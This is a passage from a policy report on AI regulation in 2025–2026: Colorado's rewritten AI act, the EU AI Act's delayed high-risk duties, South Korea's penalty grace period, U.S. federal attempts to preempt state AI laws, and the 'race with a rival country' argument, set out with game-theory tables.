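By the night of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats believed they had a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that companies give each rejected person a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. The deal collapsed over joint and several liability, under which a victim of discrimination could recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Rodriguez had removed protections that would have limited developers' liability. He offered to withdraw the liability clause, but the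 offer came too late to save the deal.

On Monday he replaced his 13-page rewrite with a bill that did little more than move the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The House passed it 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3 (The Colorado Sun, 2025). All but two of the members who voted against it were Democrats, some of whom opposed any delay. Titone withdrew her sponsorship and urged colleagues to reject the bill.

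Rodriguez told the Senate that the technology industry disliked the compromise so much that it preferred to go back to the 2024 law, the Alamosa Citizen reported. That preference makes sense if companies expected to get better terms in 2026 rather than have to obey the 2024 law. They did get better terms that year.

### Two lawsuits and a replacement

A working group of business, consumer, labour and legal representatives began meeting in autumn 2025. Polis had convened it on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and its meetings were not fully public, according to Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. Every member approved the framework the group released on 17 March 2026, although Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that members thought it needed further work.

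In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act before it took effect, arguing that the act violated the right to free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on equal protection alone. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), it claimed that the act compelled developers to discriminate by making them prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races or sexes. It also claimed that the act unlawfully permitted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

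Accounts differ on how enforcement then stopped. Scace describes the court order of 27 April as a temporary restraining order, while Lowenstein Sandler writes that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer. Both accounts would be true if the order put his promise into effect.

The legislature released Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, a week after the Justice Department's move. The House approved it on 9 May, according to PPC Land (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old act was due to take effect. A late amendment moved the start of most duties to 1 January 2027, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

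The lawsuits can't account for most of the bill's content, although their timing makes them look decisive. Kiowa County Press found the bill virtually identical, with one exception, to the March draft, which predated both suits. The suits probably made it harder to walk away from the compromise. They may also have helped the legislature accept it quickly because, as EPIC points out, the rewrite removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's case could still delay the new law.

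The table compares the 2024 act with the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Software that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
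| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after modifications | None |
| Review for discrimination | Yearly | None |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Enough to complete an impact assessment | Intended uses, data categories, known limits, instructions for use and human review |
| Public statement on systems and risks | Required of developers and deployers | None |
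| Report of discrimination to attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice that software affects a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days; data details on request |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required |
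| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required for any AI meant to interact with consumers | None |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Mostly void |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that follow a recognised framework and correct violations | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to correct a violation first |

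The biggest change is to the 2024 act's requirement that companies look for discrimination before anyone complains. The new law ends that affirmative duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and relies more on informing the person affected. But a woman whose job application is rejected can't tell from her own notice whether the software rejects women more often than men. Someone would have to compare many decisions to find out, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so.

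The law also exempts many health-care organisations from most of its duties, except when they use the software for employment or to decide who gets financial help. Lenders can often comply by giving a notice that federal law already requires. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year and assumed the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

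Some provisions of the 2026 law favour consumers. Developers and deployers generally can't use contracts to pass on liability for their own discrimination. The attorney general's duty to offer a 60-day correction period before suing ends in 2030. The law is also stronger in two respects than the revision Polis, Rodriguez and Weiser proposed in June 2024. They wanted to move away from advance disclosure and to treat the right of appeal as a right to complain to the attorney general. The law keeps notices and gives people a right to human review by the company.

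Support for the replacement was unusually broad. At the bill's first hearing, on 5 May, twelve witnesses supported it, ten wanted amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included the Colorado Technology Association, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a disability rights coalition, a teachers' union and the hospital association. The Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and two labour organisations were among those who wanted amendments.

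This is good evidence that the bill was an acceptable compromise, but weaker evidence that consumer groups preferred it to the original. By May, their realistic alternative was a law that the attorney general would not enforce and that the federal government was challenging in court. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told The Colorado Sun that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the new one offered less protection than he wanted.

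### Europe stops part of the clock

The AI Act's first bans and its duties on general-purpose models had started by August 2025. Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027.

The high-risk stage depended on harmonised standards, technical specifications that turn a legal duty into steps an engineer can follow. For example, the act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust but doesn't say how to measure either. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and none of the standards was ready for companies to use when the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The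 Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Paul, Weiss was still describing them as drafts in July.

On 3 July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU AI Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose models. The next day, a European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems in its Digital Omnibus.

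The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to the missing standards. Once the Commission decided that enough standards or other guidance existed, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. The duties would have started by December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products at the latest. Parliament and the Council rejected the movable start and fixed those two dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties could no longer begin earlier if the standards arrived early. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties for stand-alone systems will start anyway unless legislators pass another delay.

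Parliament and the Council rejected other parts of the Commission's plan. A company that decides its own system is not high-risk must still register it in an EU database, a duty the Commission wanted to drop. The two institutions also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The Omnibus still widens the legal basis for that use (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

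The hardest dispute was over whether to move AI in many regulated products out of the act's direct reach and leave it to the laws for each sector. Parliament wanted this change, but the Council resisted. Talks failed in late April 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. The deal limited the change to machinery. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this exemption to lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

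The Council adopted the text on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old high-risk duties would have started. The need to pass the delay before that deadline gave bargaining power to anyone with a condition to attach, much as a must-pass bill does in Congress. There had been widespread anger in January 2026 after users prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Parliament and the Council used the delay bill to ban AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal.

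| Duty or power | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test schemes ("regulatory sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
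| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

National Law Review warns companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) likewise notes that the act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began that day as planned, although the chief executives had wanted the duties on those models postponed too. Companies had a weaker technical case for delay there, because those duties relied on a code of practice that experts had finished, a little late, in July 2025. Orrick adds that the Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, a larger role in enforcement.

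The effects of the high-risk delay may outlast the delay itself. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have another 16 months to launch recruitment or credit-scoring systems that might never have to meet the requirements. Public authorities' systems still have to comply eventually.

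### A lapsed proposal and a law without fines

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to accompany the AI Act and help people sue over harm from AI. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* explains that courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presumed that a provider's fault caused the damage. Without such help, a victim may have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't inspect.

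The directive was on hold while legislators finished the AI Act. The Commission sent them an updated version in July 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator, had begun work on the rules that month and called the decision a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). The announcement came just after Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The directive had never become law, so its opponents did not need a vote to end it.

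South Korea postponed penalties instead of duties. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the government had promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell users about certain systems, but officials will investigate only in exceptional cases.

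The fines are small for a large company. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* gives a maximum of 30 million won, about $20,400, for failing to label generative AI. The pause in investigations probably matters more, because without investigations nobody learns how many companies comply. A critical analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A milder reading is that companies get time to learn a law they must already obey, even without fines, and officials get practical experience before they punish anyone. According to Chambers, the ministry also planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revisions, so the grace period could lead to better rules or fewer rules.

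### Repair or removal

Supporters of delay argue that it lets governments fix unworkable rules, while opponents argue that it gives industry time to get them removed. If supporters are right, we should expect governments to name a defect, fix it during the delay and then let the rules take effect. Further delays, or cuts beyond what the fix requires, would suggest that opponents are right.

In a 2025 article written after Colorado first delayed its act, Simon argued that the law had proved resilient because lobbyists had won a five-month delay but no change to its substance. He expected wholesale changes to become practically impossible as the new deadline approached. Instead, the legislature replaced the act within nine months and postponed the start again. The approaching deadline made big changes easier because it gave every side a reason to settle.

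The replacement fixed some problems by defining more precisely when software influences a decision and by dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, the issue that had ended the August deal. But the complaints in the June 2024 letter were about a broad definition of AI and the burden on small companies. Legislators could have addressed both with a narrower definition and an exemption for small firms. They dropped impact assessments even for the largest companies, which went well beyond what was needed to address those complaints.

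The delay did not necessarily cause that result. Legislators postpone laws that are already in political trouble, so many postponed laws would probably end up weaker even if postponement did no harm. Colorado's governor promised a revision 14 months before the first delay. If the act had taken effect on 1 February 2026, though, it would have been in force for two months before xAI sued, and companies would already have paid for their first assessments. Repeal would then have saved them less, and some consumers might have had a protection to defend.

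The EU's delay fits the repair account better. The missing standards were a real defect, the new dates are fixed, and legislators left most of the high-risk duties in place. But the repair depends on work that the standards bodies and the Commission have not finished. The Commission also quickly dropped its promise not to pause, which gives companies reason to doubt the new deadline. Companies that expect another delay may postpone their preparations and then cite their unreadiness as a reason to grant one.

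The AI Act's bans and its duties on general-purpose models escaped postponement, and both had already started when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Their early start may have protected them, or they may simply have had more support or fewer technical problems. Still, legislators who expect a campaign for delay have some reason to start part of a law early, even if only a modest part is ready.

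## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Colorado's legislators replaced their own law, but Congress can also override a state AI law that everyone who voted for it still supports. Since May 2025, federal opponents of state AI laws have tried to do this through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a legislative framework and an agency statement. Members of both parties have offered federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute that overrides state AI laws.

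### Ceiling, moratorium and floor

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can specify which state laws a statute overrides, which is called express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A federal agency can override state law too, but only when it acts with the force of law and within the powers Congress gave it.

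Preemption clauses differ in which state laws they allow. A ceiling sets a federal standard and forbids states to require more. A moratorium forbids state rules for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. A floor sets a federal minimum and lets states require more.

Illinois's 2026 law will require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Congress could instead require an audit every two years, or pass a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal audit.

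| Federal law | Effect on Illinois's yearly audit | Audits a large developer would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, audit every two years | Void | One every two years |
| Moratorium, no federal audit | Unenforceable until the moratorium ends | None |
| Floor, audit every two years | Stands, because it is stricter | One every year |

If Congress required audits every six months, the federal law would override Illinois's rule even if it set only a minimum standard. Real laws are harder to rank because a state might require fewer audits than Congress but give the auditor more access or cover more companies. Someone, probably a court, would have to decide which law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast lists this among the open questions about the latest federal bill.

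A bare moratorium on state AI laws is legally vulnerable because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't simply order states not to legislate. To preempt state law, a federal provision has to regulate private parties or give them rights. Defenders of a moratorium could answer that it gives AI companies a right to be free of state rules, which is roughly how the Court explained an older airline law.

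### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. It set no federal safety duties in return. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

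Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, so the clause had to have a real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. A state that took a share of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also endangered money from the existing $42.5 billion broadband programme, BEAD. If she was right, states that kept their AI laws would have risked losing funds they already planned to spend.

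Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. Child-safety groups feared it would override state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Populist Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, saw it as a favour to large technology companies. These opponents disagreed about how to regulate AI, but opposing the moratorium only required them to agree that states should keep the power to do so.

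On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. They cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics pointed out that companies could use those words to challenge the exempt laws in court. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to remove the clause, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

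The 99–1 vote to remove the preemption clause exaggerates the opposition to it. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The vote is better evidence that senators did not want to be on the losing side than that 99 of them opposed preemption.

### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to put in the annual defence bill. Trump publicly called for one federal standard. In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they would look for another bill to carry the measure, and the final defence bill left preemption out. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)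 counts this as the second failed attempt in Congress.

Both failures involved bills that their leaders badly wanted to pass. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill protects it from members who mildly dislike it, but less so from strong opponents, because the bill's managers will drop a clause that might stop the rest from passing. The defence bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and the preemption language included no federal safety rules to attract them.

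### Order 14365 and the search for existing law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's statement. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build networks. The order told officials to draft a federal law too, but barred them from proposing to override state rules on child safety, an issue that had helped defeat the moratorium.

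An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade courts that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids what a state has done. The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though most of the farmers who bore its costs were in other states. When the Justice Department intervened against Colorado's 2024 act, it relied on equal protection instead. Even a complete victory would have had little bearing on laws about safety plans and audits, which don't require companies to prevent discrimination.

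The funding condition resembles Cruz's, but it comes from the president instead of Congress. Congress may attach conditions to the money it grants, within limits, but it created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws. A state that lost money could argue that Congress never approved the condition. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast. The condition could still pressure states, since a state short of money may not want to wait years for a judgment.

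On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress its framework, which has no legal force, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, praised the framework but added that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". The civil liberties group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

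On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Order 14365 had called for the commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The proposed statement treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks before the vote. Federal law preempts almost any state law to the extent that the two conflict, so the dispute is over whether a conflict exists. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is guidance that a judge need not accept, though a company could cite it when a state sues.

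| Attempt | Legal force | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Would have been a statute | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence-bill language | Would have been a statute | Leaders left it out |
| Order 14365 | Binds federal agencies | One intervention, in Colorado; the state rewrote its law before a final ruling |
| White House framework | None | No statute based on it |
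| FTC policy statement | Guidance, once final | Still a proposal in late November |

The executive campaign probably had more effect through politics than through law. A White House letter helped stop a Republican's bill in Utah, where the president's party controls the legislature. Illinois, Connecticut and California, which have Democratic governors, passed AI laws after the order. This comparison may understate the order's effect, since it omits any bills that state legislators chose not to introduce because of it. The pressure in Utah did not last. Doug Fiefia, the bill's author, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Keith reports that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

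### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety duties with preemption. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also covers the workforce, AI literacy and cybersecurity, but its rules on frontier models are the most important part for many companies.

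According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, hire licensed auditors, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could have won reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

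In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It left alone laws on how people use or deploy AI, laws that apply to everyone, and ordinary lawsuits for damages. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would affect. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the other require watermarks on AI-generated content. Her office also said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. For a state regulator, federalizing a law is much like abolishing it, though companies would still have owed similar duties to the federal government.

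The preemption would have ended after three years, but accounts differ on whether the federal duties would have ended too. Broadband Breakfast reported that the audit and transparency requirements would expire, whereas the summary mentions a time limit only for preemption. If both expired, each side would have had something to lose without a renewal. If only preemption expired, the states would have regained their powers while the federal duties continued, and companies would have needed a second deal around 2029.

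Few people liked the trade. Tech Times reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and a formal commission of House Democrats almost universally rejected it. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were partly concerned about the line between developing a model and using one. For instance, a state rule about what a chatbot may tell a child can force a company to retrain the model, and the company might call that a rule on development.

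### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. Saxena reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

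The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, replaced the single revenue threshold with three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
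| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

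The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The assessment for very large developers also evaluates whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's test, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass while carrying a considerable risk.

The spending test partly fixes a weakness of New York's law, which lets a well-funded laboratory avoid the main duties if it earns too little. But a company still needs more than $50 million in revenue over three years to count as large, so a laboratory with no product would escape the framework and audit rules. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods allowed companies to train dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to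 pass another law to cover them.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. The June summary contains nothing comparable.

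The revised bill dropped some protections. In its statement *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the AI policy advocacy group ARI complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns but still objected to the preemption clause.

That clause, Section 9, is much narrower than the June version. It covers only the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate those who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft and now supports the bill.

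The narrower clause would last longer because Section 9 has no sunset. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention one either. Some people still describe the bill as a three-year freeze. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised it on that basis at a panel on 1 December, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more to a clause with no end date.

Another problem with Section 9 is that it bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers without explaining what "new" means. The sponsors' July summary says the clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state could argue that its law is older than the federal act and so imposes nothing new. A company could cite the summary in response, but a court would start from the text.

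The bill could also leave a gap in enforcement. The federal framework and audit duties would begin up to a year after enactment, or later for a company that had just become large, but Section 9 has no delayed start. A state could therefore lose the power to enforce its law months before the federal replacement applied. During those months, the bill would in effect impose a moratorium on the three subjects. Sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

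### What a patchwork costs

The usual case for preemption is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Schruers argued this at the December panel. He said that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He expected small businesses to bear the heaviest burden, and thought some might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

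In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore mainly a forecast of economic growth rather than a measure of what companies spend on compliance. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so $561 billion of revenue implies more than $3 trillion of additional output. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity.

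Even if those assumptions were right, the estimate would not apply to the FRONTIER Act. The estimate covers preemption in general, while Section 9 would displace three kinds of duty on companies that train AI models. The duties in California, New York and Illinois fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so removing them would do little for a small business that uses AI to screen job applicants. Section 9 also would not address age verification, Schruers's example, because it expressly leaves laws that protect minors to the states.

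The state frontier laws are also more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois modelled its own on both. The laws still differ in places, such as whether incidents must be reported within 72 hours or 15 days, but a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both. Fiefia argues that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

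A company can't train one model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may in practice decide how everyone's models are built. People in other states have no vote on that decision. This is a better argument for federal rules than the cost of paperwork. Fiefia accepts part of it. He opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The argument supports a federal safety law, but it doesn't settle whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules.

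### How the price of preemption rose

Under Obernolte and Trahan's bargain, companies would accept federal duties and states would give up some of their own rules. The terms have become steadily less favorable to the companies.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection |
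| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three kinds of duty on developers, with no end date | Tiered duties, adequacy assessments, emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | The July approach, with wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build AI |

State legislation explains part of the shift. In the spring of 2025 no state had a frontier safety law, so companies would remain almost unregulated if Congress did nothing. By the summer of 2026 three large states had such laws, and companies would remain subject to them if Congress deadlocked. This made preemption more valuable to the industry and gave its supporters a reason to offer more in exchange for it. State officials and safety groups also had laws to defend and could compare any federal offer with them.

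Developers will accept only so much federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. The state laws are fairly light, with penalties of $1 million for a first violation in California and New York, so a large developer might prefer them to continuing outside assessment and a federal power to stop its models. CCIA was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July.

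After Democrats won majorities in both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The full text was to follow later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The new version would turn Section 9 into floor preemption. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

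A federal floor gives a national company very little beyond fewer duplicate reports, because the company already has to satisfy the strictest state. Companies might be more interested in the July bill's emergency procedure, which would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure includes deadlines, written reasons and a right to a hearing, which may appeal to companies after the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June. The protection would be incomplete, since officials could still restrict a model on other grounds.

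Obernolte told a broadband conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill ready for a House vote in December. The House had not passed it when the panel met on 1 December, and it will lapse if Congress does not enact it before 3 January. A Democratic House could then pass a federal minimum standard, which states could exceed, without Republican votes. In the Senate, Trahan's version would need four Republican votes to end debate, and Trump could veto it. A bill that limited how strict state rules could be would need to pass the Democratic majorities.

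None of the three panellists expected a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time, and Schruers predicted some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 without a federal statute to override it, and Illinois will have a year to prepare its first audits.

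## The argument that a rival country will get ahead

Opponents of state, federal and European AI rules share the argument that a government should drop a restriction because a rival country will not accept it and will get ahead. This race argument is persuasive partly because even people who think a rule would prevent harm can agree with it.

### Three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The rule slows the country's own developers.
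2. The rival will not match the rule.
3. The lead matters more than the harm the rule prevents.

If all three premises are true, the country should drop the rule.

Showing that a rule slows developers enough to matter requires estimating the delay and comparing it with the country's lead. A week's delay means little to a country that is half a year ahead. Showing that the rival will not match the rule requires knowing what rules its government already has and how it responds to offers. The hardest claim to support is that staying ahead matters more than the harm the rule is meant to prevent, because that harm may never have happened before.

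A more ambitious version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let a state dominate all others, national security depends on which state gets that power, and some other country is racing or likely to race. On these assumptions, almost any delay looks dangerous. If the winner would gain only a larger share of the software market, the case for accepting serious risks is much weaker.

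### Two countries and one rule

Suppose two countries have the same safety rule and each must decide whether to keep it. The payoffs below follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first table, with country A's payoff listed first. For now, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops the rule | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

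If B keeps the rule, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 0 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Dropping is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both drop the rule and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that a country gets only 2.5, instead of 4, for dropping the rule alone.

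| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A drops the rule | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

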